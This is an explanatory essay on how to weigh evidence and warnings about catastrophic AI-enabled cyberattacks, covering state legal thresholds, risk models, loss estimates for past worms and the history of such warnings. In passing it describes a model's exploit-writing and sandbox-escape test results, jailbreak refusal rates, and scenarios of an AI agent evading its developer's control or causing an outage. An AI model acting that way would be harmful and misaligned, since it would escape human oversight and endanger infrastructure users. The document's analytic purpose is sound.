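# Evidence and testability of warnings about catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks

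## What counts as a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack, and what counts as evidence for one?

A catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that does harm above some very high threshold, in money or lives, and that would have been impossible, smaller or much more expensive to carry out without artificial intelligence. No such attack has yet reached the scale people warn about, which is usually tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a country losing its power, water or banking. The warnings come from AI executives, officials and researchers. In Axios' *The Big One*, seven former senior officials and security experts described what such an attack might look like. Former US defense secretary Leon Panetta spoke of tools able to "paralyze a country". Michael Hayden, who once ran the CIA, thought an attack of unprecedented size was certain but said he didn't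 know when it would come, suggesting "maybe one year, five years".

Legislatures and companies already act on such warnings. California's law on catastrophic AI risk took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model named Astra after tests of its hacking ability, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No AI-enabled catastrophe prompted any of these decisions. California's legislators found only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could" have dangerous capabilities. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it handles such capabilities, OpenAI accepted that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

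No catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack has happened, so the danger can't be judged in the usual way, by counting past cases. The evidence is indirect: attacks that people carried out without AI, smaller incidents that involved AI, tests of AI models, forecasts, and risk models, which spell out the steps from a capability to a harm and give an estimate for each. To weigh any of this evidence, readers need to know how large an attack the speaker means and which step toward it the evidence concerns.

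### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a repair that protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has a patch ready.

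A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. A botnet is a collection of hijacked machines that one attacker controls and can use, for instance, to flood a website with traffic. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers, so an attack on them can cut off water or electricity as well as data.

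Some combinations of these are far more dangerous than others. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organization GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) concentrate on the data-damaging worm, which spreads by itself across large numbers of systems and encrypts, wipes or corrupts their data. Building one requires what they call an elite exploit, which is attack code that works against widely used software, remotely gives the attacker high-privilege control and needs no action by the victim. They think this requirement most limits who can launch such a worm. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that developing the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

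### How large is catastrophic?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in the online archive of AI laws AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or if the incident involves the model evading the control of its developer or user.

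New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. The original version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced these figures with California's. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also repeats California's limit on which cyberattacks count.

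OpenAI sets a far higher bar. Its framework covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Academic writers sometimes set the bar higher still. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of what "catastrophic" covers.

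| Definition | People | Money | Condition on AI's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Model acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Frontier AI makes the outcome newly possible, at that scale or cost or for that attacker |
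| Chin | Several million dead, as an example | No figure | None in the definition |

Suppose that criminals use a model to write the exploit for a worm, then choose when to release it and do so themselves, and the worm does $10 billion of damage. The attack is AI-enabled and does ten times the damage that California's threshold requires. It still falls outside the statute's definition because people directed it, though it would qualify if an AI agent had planned and launched the same worm with nobody watching. In both cases, the damage is about a twentieth of what OpenAI's definition requires and falls far short of Chin's standard.

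The definitions also differ in the kind of loss they count. The two states count loss of property, "tangible or intangible", and exclude falls in share prices. OpenAI counts economic damage of any sort. If a factory stands idle for a week with its machines unharmed, the lost output is economic damage, but neither statute has a rule on whether lost sales are lost property. The words "single incident" exclude even more. Some of the former officials who spoke to Axios thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one. A thousand separate ransomware attacks at $50 million each would cost $50 billion, but none would reach the California threshold.

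Whether a cyber catastrophe has already happened therefore depends on the damage threshold, so warnings of one need to state the threshold they use. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 worm made without modern AI, caused about $10 billion in damage, and they think a worst-case attack of this kind might cause on the order of $100 billion. NotPetya was a catastrophe by a $1 billion standard, but even the worst worm they consider plausible would fall at or just below OpenAI's threshold.

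### Four claims inside one warning

Someone who warns of an AI-enabled catastrophe usually makes four claims. The first is that a model can do some task, such as writing an exploit. The second is that this ability gives attackers uplift, meaning that a given attacker can do more with the model than with the other tools at hand. The third is that somebody will use the model in a large attack, and the fourth is that the damage will pass the threshold. Chin's scheme has a similar order, with a model's capability as the hazard, an attack as the event and the harm as the consequence. Different evidence bears on each claim, and it is much better for the earlier claims than for the later ones.

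Tests can nearly settle the capability claim. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which the framework defines by what a model can do, without reference to damage. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra also did well on this set, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

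This is strong evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, but weaker evidence about worms. The browser attack began when the browser opened a prepared file, and a second attack, on an operating system, started from an account already on the machine. An elite exploit, as Halstead and Righetti define it, requires neither. The announcement does not estimate damage.

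Uplift depends on what an attacker can get out of the model and on what the attacker already had. Two days after that announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards and with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group (*Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, while its predecessor refused 59 percent. So the public model gives an outsider less than the laboratory's results suggest, though a refusal rate per request is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who can keep trying.

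The natural test of uplift is an experiment comparing people who work with the model to similar people who work without it. Halstead and Righetti would be worried if a study found that frontier models enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. That figure is a success rate, and it measures uplift only if very few such hackers could succeed unaided, an assumption that fits their account of the bottleneck. They do not think the bar has been met. Their closest candidate is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which had not been public without strong cyber safeguards when they wrote. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable equivalent with no safeguards would meet the bar.

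How much danger a model adds can depend on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that it is beyond the reach of existing tools without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. California's act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Legislators added that clause while narrowing the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A model released this year might offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 but very little over last year's model. Both figures could be correct, so a warning that doesn't state its baseline is hard to check.

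Evidence about whether somebody will use the capability in a large attack comes from past attackers, their motives and what held others back, not from benchmarks. Halstead and Righetti point out that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would try again if AI lowered the barrier. The threat of retaliation may deter states, however. Paul Nakasone, who headed the US National Security Agency, told Axios that governments know the United States would respond to an attack, perhaps outside cyberspace. He also raised the possibility that a state already inside the systems behind food or water supplies could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage, in which case a catastrophe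 could happen without anyone intending it. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey disagreed sharply about how willing states are to attack, and a laboratory test seems unlikely to settle that disagreement.

Whether the damage claim holds depends on how many organizations run the same software, how fast they recover and a good deal of luck. Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, show that damage is only loosely tied to the attackers' capability. The attackers had much the same technical advantage in both cases, since both worms used exploits that had leaked from the National Security Agency a few weeks earlier. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that modest changes to the code could have brought either to around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill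 switch.

Proving the capability claim does not prove the damage claim, because the damage also depends on several further steps. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the probability of the capability at 95 percent, of uplift given the capability at 60 percent, of use in a large attack within a year given uplift at 20 percent, and of damage above $10 billion given such an attack at 10 percent. The probability of all four is about 1.1 percent, and a flawless demonstration of the capability raises it to only 1.2 percent. For a skeptic who had put the capability at 20 percent but shared the other estimates, the same demonstration raises the total fivefold, from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. How alarming a reader finds a test result can therefore reasonably depend on how likely they already thought the capability was.

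The later terms depend partly on the first. A stronger model may make more people capable of the attack, and more attempts mean more chances of a disaster. But that is a further claim about attackers and needs its own evidence.

Policy also depends on marginal risk, which is the expected harm with an AI capability available minus the expected harm without it. Unlike uplift, which describes a single attacker, marginal risk also accounts for defenders. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI currently gives defenders an advantage, though it may be temporary. If defenders use AI to patch vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them, marginal risk could be small or even negative despite large uplift.

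Using a risk model, Halstead and Righetti estimate that if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could build elite exploits, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide confidence intervals. Their survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they ask readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude. They also assume by default that anyone can download the AI models and run them without safeguards.

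### When is a warning testable?

"AI could cause a cyber catastrophe" is a claim about what is possible, so even a hundred years without a catastrophe would not contradict it. Chin complains that writers mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, with few concrete steps from present systems to the harm. Spelling out the steps helps, but a plausible path still shows only that one could happen.

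A claim about catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks is testable if some observation should change its probability. This standard is more useful than strict refutation, which is too much to ask of such claims. An observation should change the probability if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. The ratio of the two likelihoods measures how far the odds should move.

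Hayden gave no figure with his warning, but suppose he meant a 90 percent chance of an unprecedented attack within five years, and a skeptic says 5 percent. Five years without such an attack would have a probability of 10 percent if Hayden is right and 95 percent if the skeptic is. Those years would be a real test, because they would shift the odds against Hayden by a factor of about nine and a half. Five quiet years would barely shift the odds between a yearly risk of 2 percent and one of 1 percent, because they have a probability of about 90 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

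Years without a catastrophic attack are strong evidence against confident warnings that one would happen soon, but they barely help distinguish one small risk from another. The difference between small risks can still matter, because a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a 2 percent chance is an expected loss of $2 billion. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which estimate is right, so any test has to look at the steps that come before one.

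A warning becomes easier to test as it names an actor, a target, an amount of damage and a date. An example would be: "By the end of 2027, a criminal group without state backing will use an AI model to build a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage to companies in Europe and North America." A state's attack would not fulfill it, nor would a $3 billion worm, nor anything in 2029. This precision has a price. Each detail makes the prediction less likely to come true, and if it fails, the vague warning still stands. The failure counts against the wider worry only as far as the person who issued the warning had said beforehand that this version was likely. (Scoring such forecasts also takes rules on who settles the damage figure.)

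Some warnings can be partly tested as stated. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that he expects "the big one" to hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best weapons on everything makes no sense. A simultaneous attack on power, hospitals and telecommunications would be evidence against his prediction. Jen Easterly, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said that AI scales up existing weaknesses and does not create entirely new cyber risk. If she is right, familiar attacks should become larger and more frequent before unfamiliar ones appear.

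Halstead and Righetti went further and asked their respondents for the probability that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The question specifies a type of attack, an amount of damage and a year, but not an attacker. Respondents answered it first on the assumption that AI would improve no further, then on the assumption that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could build elite exploits. The median answer was roughly three times as high under the second assumption. Neither assumption held in 2026. Models became much better at writing exploits, but Halstead and Righetti do not think the one-quarter threshold was reached. A year without such a worm would therefore be only weak evidence against either estimate, because a conditional forecast is properly tested only when its condition is met.

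## How much damage have cyberattacks done so far?

Researchers have studied the cost of two large cyberattacks, the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya, with some care. Halstead and Righetti use round figures of $1 billion for WannaCry, from a range of $1 billion to $4 billion, and $10 billion for NotPetya, from a range of $3 billion to $10 billion. They think the two worms may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. In a US government review they cite, the costliest other large attacks were the data thefts from the Office of Personnel Management ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million).

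*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) has a much longer list, with much higher total losses. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, searched public sources for events since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He found 24, with losses of about $356 billion, though a summary elsewhere in the article adds up to $378 billion. Ten of them cost $10 billion or more, and NotPetya ranks tenth. He had already objected, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, to the US government's description of NotPetya as the costliest attack in history.

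| Event | Year | Published estimates, in dollars of the time | Johansmeyer's choice, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $30 billion to $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $4 billion to $38.5 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $9 billion to $19.8 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $7.7 billion to $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $3 billion to $57 billion | $13 billion |
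| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage | 2024 | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

Neither account includes an attack that caused more than $100 billion in damage, but they disagree about how often attacks have passed $10 billion. This greatly affects any estimate of the base rate, or how often such attacks have happened in the past. Events from 1998 to 2004 make up 82 percent of Johansmeyer's total losses. The seven events since 2009 add up to about $24 billion, and only NotPetya among them passed $10 billion. Whether attacks have passed that threshold ten times in 27 years or closer to once therefore depends on whether the early figures are reliable.

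### Where the totals come from

By his own account, Johansmeyer had 93 estimates from 20 sources, several of them popular articles listing the worst computer viruses. For ten of the 24 events, he had only one estimate or a few identical ones that may have been copied from each other. His one source for Chernobyl, a 1998 virus, gave a range from $250 million to several billion, and he settled on $1 billion by what he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For Melissa, a 1999 worm, he rejected the FBI's estimate of $80 million as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. The FBI's figure is better supported, because the worm's creator accepted in a plea agreement that he had caused more than $80 million in damage, though that amount is only a minimum.

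Many of the largest early figures come from one security firm, Mi2g, which is Johansmeyer's only source for eight events. Mi2g kept its model private, and critics said it had a financial motive to produce big numbers because they attract reporters and customers. Halstead and Righetti compared its figures with an annual survey in which hundreds of US organizations reported their losses. Mi2g's data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. If losses had grown at the survey's pace, the 2003 total would be about $4 billion instead of $120 billion.

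Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more. Johansmeyer replies that the criticism of Mi2g is perhaps the greatest sign of the firm's credibility. This is hard to accept, since firms that publish bad numbers attract criticism too. His better point is that even exaggerated losses look small beside those from natural disasters.

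Dividing the early figures by ten would reduce SoBig and MyDoom to about $7 billion each. Only NotPetya and two worms from 2007 and 2008, StormWorm and Conficker, would still exceed $10 billion. StormWorm's figure has one source. Conficker infected millions of computers, but according to Halstead and Righetti its makers never used it for a significant attack, so a cost of $16 billion would need an explanation. Excluding these two worms as well would leave NotPetya as the only attack above $10 billion in about thirty years.

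Recent estimates can be just as hard to check. The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, and nobody has published a calculation behind it. The Express Tribune reported soon after the attack that the analytics firm Cyence put the figure at only $850 million. Cyence is also the source of the usual $4 billion estimate for WannaCry, so by its figures WannaCry cost far more than NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti conclude the reverse. For the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, published estimates run up to $15.8 billion. Johansmeyer uses $1 billion, which he says in The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* came from private conversations with insurance executives. He may well be right, but other researchers can't verify the figure.

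### One estimate in detail

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's damage and explains its method. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that the worm had hit, and ended up with eight large listed companies. The eight reported total costs of $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

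The three economists then compared the profits of companies that bought from these eight with those of similar firms that did not. The customers' profits fell by about $7.3 billion on a conservative estimate, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The economists found no significant effect on the eight firms' suppliers. Together with the eight firms' own losses, the total is $9.1 billion, or roughly $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Four-fifths of that total is a statistical inference about the customers' losses.

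The result could overstate the loss to society. When customers could not use FedEx, some presumably paid a rival, and the rival's gain offsets part of the loss. The method can count this gain as extra damage, because the gain widens the gap between the affected firms and the firms used for comparison. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. Beiersdorf, one of the eight, said €35 million of its sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

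There are equally good reasons to think the result is too low. Crosignani and colleagues left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies and hospitals. Ukraine had about three-quarters of all infections. Halstead and Righetti roughly corrected for the missing Ukrainian losses and got a total of about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also estimated NotPetya's damage another way and got a much lower figure, $2.6 billion worldwide. They started with a statement by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost the country 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $560 million. They divided this by an estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine and adjusted the cost per machine to the income of each affected country. They trust this estimate less. The infection count comes from an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company, who based it on the cases he had seen himself. The head of Ukraine's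 cyber police called the damage figures "rather arbitrary calculations" in the article that quoted the minister.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused between $1 billion and $4 billion in damage. They got the higher figure by multiplying WannaCry's 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per machine, about $17,000. They treat it as an upper limit because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. They got the lower figure by scaling up from losses of about £6 million in English hospitals, and they say they have little confidence in it. If they instead assume that the world economy lost the same share as England's health service did, the total ranges from $4.4 billion to $68 billion, depending on which estimate of the health service's losses they use.

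These numbers show that NotPetya did more than $1 billion of economic damage, but not whether it did more than $10 billion.

### What the totals leave out

In the survey that Halstead and Righetti used to check Mi2g, 20 percent of organizations admitted that they did not report every intrusion to law enforcement. Johansmeyer worries more about exaggeration than underreporting, because an event large enough for his list would span many countries and attract attention. This is plausible for a worm that stops ports and factories, but less convincing for an intrusion that its victims can keep quiet.

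His list also excludes events below $800 million and any attack on a single company, however expensive. It is therefore little help in assessing whether many smaller attacks could do as much harm as one big one, as some former US officials have worried.

Neither Johansmeyer nor Halstead and Righetti count deaths or injuries, although the laws in California and New York do. NotPetya encrypted virtually all the Windows systems in a group of Ukrainian hospitals, infected all the Windows systems in one American hospital network and left Merck unable to supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A damage total in dollars doesn't show whether anyone died or was seriously injured as a result. So the record of losses gives no base rate for attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

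Dollar totals also leave out political effects. The theft from the Office of Personnel Management exposed security-clearance data on millions of Americans. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to China, and its $760 million cost is a poor measure of what the data were worth to China. NotPetya was part of a Russian campaign against Ukraine that also included attacks on the power grid. Halstead and Righetti point out that Ukrainian incomes were a tenth to a twentieth of those in other affected countries, so a loss that hurt Ukrainians badly adds little to the dollar total.

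### Attacks that could have been worse

Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry checked whether a gibberish web address was live, and stopped if it was. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which prevented most further damage. Until then, the number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage if infections had kept doubling at that rate on unpatched machines, with the same cost per infection. After ten more hours, there would have been 78 million infections and $674 billion of damage. After thirteen more hours, the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers and caused $3.9 trillion of damage.

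They don't believe these larger figures. A worm spreads more slowly once it has infected a third to a half of its possible victims, and by then owners are disconnecting machines and installing patches. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Two other crude methods, both based on what officials said about NotPetya's effects in Ukraine, give estimates of $408 billion and $25 billion.

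As a check, Halstead and Righetti used scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a worm spreads by email, infects between 1.5 and 3.6 percent of the world's computers, and causes between $85 billion and $193 billion in damage. They used these scenarios to arrive at their worst case of about $100 billion for the 2017 worms. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion. Newer versions of Windows withstood WannaCry, and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting many others.

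NotPetya's damage was limited for different reasons. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine and planted it in accounting software that firms there used for their taxes. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. Some of these companies were also lucky. Maersk, for example, nearly lost all its data, and one crucial backup survived only because a blackout in Ghana had taken it offline shortly before the worm struck.

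An attack that never happened is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what would have had to change for it to happen. For WannaCry to do far more harm, its makers only had to leave out a single check, which would have taken no new skills or aims. The episode is therefore good evidence that people who had already launched a worm could have made it much more damaging. A worldwide NotPetya would have required an attacker who wanted worldwide damage. Russia chose a narrower target, which is some evidence that capable states hold back. WannaCry's makers may also have held back, but nobody knows why they included the check. Halstead and Righetti mention a claim that the worm escaped before it was finished, but they also think its makers may have wanted a way to control its spread, in which case the limit was deliberate.

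Both attacks would also have been smaller if more owners had installed the patch for the flaw, which Microsoft had issued before either worm appeared. Someone who imagines only how past attacks could have been worse will overestimate the risk.

A fairer approach is to count each near miss as a fraction of a disaster. Suppose each of the two worms had a 10 percent chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. That makes 0.2 expected disasters in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about a 1.2 percent chance per year. If each worm's chance was 1 percent, the rate falls to about 0.12 percent per year. These rates are only as reliable as the guessed probabilities used to calculate them.

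Johansmeyer thinks that cyber losses have a natural ceiling because the damage is easier to reverse. After a hurricane, as he argues in War on the Rocks, repair crews have to reach tens of thousands of separate places, sometimes through debris. The totals so far fit his view. According to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), natural disasters did $635.8 billion of damage in 2024 alone, against about $350 billion for all cyber catastrophes since 1998. (Johansmeyer's own figure for natural disasters in 2024 is $320 billion, so even well-studied losses can differ by a factor of two.)

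In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer also reads Ukraine's loss of 0.5 percent of GDP as a sign that the harm has limits. Halstead and Righetti got $408 billion by applying the same 0.5 percent to the whole world economy. A country can absorb a loss of that share, but a worldwide loss of that share would exceed everything on Johansmeyer's list combined. His argument is therefore good evidence against ruin but much weaker evidence against a $100 billion attack.

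### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The crash was an accident, so it isn't evidence about attackers, but it is evidence of the damage mass computer failure can do. The outage lasted for days and grounded planes (Gorelick, 2024). It disrupted one in four companies in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, including all the airlines, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

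The $5.4 billion figure comes from the insurance firm Parametrix, whose *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies and excludes Microsoft. Average losses ranged from $6 million per manufacturer to $143 million per airline. Health care lost the most of any sector, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

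Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's estimate of $1.7 billion, mainly because Parametrix's figure seemed to him too high given what insurers expected to pay. This is not a strong objection, because Parametrix itself expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the loss. Another firm, CyberCube, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, as CIO Dive reported. If insurers covered 10 to 20 percent of the damage, the total would be between $2 billion and $15 billion.

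The outage shows that a disruption can be widespread without causing $100 billion in losses. A single update disrupted a quarter of Fortune 500 companies on the same day, and their direct losses were about $5.4 billion. Losses at smaller firms, in other countries and among the victims' customers would add to the total. If customers lost four times as much as the companies directly hit, as they did with NotPetya, the Fortune 500 companies and their customers would have lost $27 billion together. This estimate is probably too high, because many customers can wait a few days for service to return.

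A deliberate attack that reached as many machines as CrowdStrike's update could cost much more. The update did not wipe anyone's data, and the company wanted its customers working again. An attacker could destroy data and backups, then strike again during the recovery. The damage may therefore depend more on how long victims stay offline than on how many machines fail on the first day.

### What thirty years of losses imply

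Two simple calculations illustrate how much we can infer from the record about an attack that costs more than $100 billion. Both assume that the underlying rate stays the same from year to year.

No catastrophic cyberattack has happened in about 30 years, and that record alone limits how high the yearly chance of one could be. If the chance each year is p, the chance of 30 years without an attack is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 9.5 percent. The record therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly chance above roughly 10 percent. This is an upper bound, not an estimate, because the record also fits much lower rates. A true rate of 1 percent a year would produce 30 years without an attack about 74 percent of the time, and a rate of 0.1 percent would do so about 97 percent of the time.

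The second calculation produces an actual estimate by extrapolating from smaller attacks to larger ones. It assumes that losses follow a power law, meaning that the number of attacks costing at least x dollars is proportional to x raised to the power −α. If α is 1, attacks ten times as large are ten times as rare, but if α is 0.5, they are only about 3.2 times as rare (the square root of ten). So if a $10 billion attack happens once in 30 years, a $100 billion attack happens once in 300 years with an α of 1 and about once in 95 years with an α of 0.5.

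The starting rate matters as much as the exponent. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, and they derive a base rate of about 13 percent a year. Johansmeyer's list gives a far higher rate.

| Starting point | $100 billion attack, exponent 1 | $100 billion attack, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attack of $10 billion or more in 30 years | Once in 300 years | Once in 95 years |
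| Worms of $1 billion or more at 13 percent a year (Halstead and Righetti) | Once in 770 years | Once in 77 years |
| Ten attacks of $10 billion or more in 27 years (Johansmeyer) | Once in 27 years | Once in 8.5 years |

The bottom right figure is hard to reconcile with the record. At that rate, we would expect about three attacks above $100 billion in the 27 years, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 4 percent. Either the estimates of early losses are too high or the tail is thinner than an exponent of 0.5 implies. The other five figures, which range from once in 27 years to once in 770 years, are consistent with the record.

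Even these estimates are less reliable than they appear. A single event in 30 years is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about once in 5 years to once in 1,200. The exponents are assumptions, because there are too few attacks, and the loss estimates are too poor, to fit a tail reliably. A power law also ignores the upper limit on real losses. If Johansmeyer is right that reversibility caps the damage, or if Halstead and Righetti's $150 billion is close to the maximum, the probability of larger losses must start to fall faster than a power law predicts somewhere near the sizes that matter here.

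Which attacks deserve the most attention also depends on the exponent. In the first row of the table, $10 billion attacks cost about $0.33 billion a year on average. Attacks that cost $100 billion are rarer, but their average yearly cost is the same if the exponent is 1 and about $1.05 billion, three times as much, if it is 0.5.

### Why AI may change the rate

The rate of these attacks varied even before modern AI. Fourteen of Johansmeyer's 24 events happened by 2004, before better security put large worms out of most individual hackers' reach. AI could bring such attacks back within their reach. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents guessed that there are about five states in the top class of attackers and between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. In recent years, the frequency of attacks has reflected the decisions of a few governments, so it would be a poor guide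 to the future if AI enabled even a small share of the individuals to build elite exploits. AI could also help attackers avoid mistakes like those that may have stopped WannaCry.

Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, and AI could favor either side. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed the standard arguments about which side has the advantage, found 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict, and concluded that there is no single answer.

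Halstead and Righetti argue that AI can speed up writing both exploits and patches, but does less to make owners install the patches. For widely used software, they think it plausible that 90 percent of installations happen within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for about that long after its release. Later the effect could reverse, as companies use AI to remove flaws before they sell the software. The risk might jump with each new model and then fall back, and an average over 30 years would not show these changes.

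If AI changed the rate of catastrophic attacks in 2026, the quiet years before then can't be used to put an upper limit on the current rate. At the same 95 percent confidence, one quiet year after the change would rule out only a yearly chance above 95 percent, and two would rule out a chance above about 78 percent. The older record is still useful for judging how quickly companies recover and how losses spread to their customers, but it is much less useful for estimating how many people will soon be able to launch an attack.

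## Why have warnings of cyber catastrophe been doubted for thirty years?

American officials and researchers have warned of a catastrophic cyberattack since the early 1990s, and none has happened. Skeptics see the current warnings about AI as the latest in a series of false alarms. How much that history should count against the current warnings depends on what the earlier ones assumed and why they turned out wrong.

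### Four warnings before AI

In 1995, the research organization RAND ran an exercise to help the US Defense Department develop a strategy for "information warfare". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the exercise, which RAND staged six times in five months. Senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary crisis, using a method called "The Day After" that came from studies of nuclear proliferation. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while hackers attack the United States. The hackers knock out telephone and power networks, disrupt banks and crash planes and trains, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age*.

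Molander and colleagues listed seven defining features of this kind of war. One was a low entry cost. Attackers might need only expertise and access to important networks, without much money or a state behind them. The exercise couldn't test this, because its designers had decided in advance what the attackers could do. Later events partly supported it, since individual hackers released worms that spread very widely between 1998 and 2005. But in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that most states and all nonstate groups still lacked the skill to cause physical damage with cyberattacks. He added that for over a decade, people had predicted every year that nonstate groups would have that skill in two or three years.

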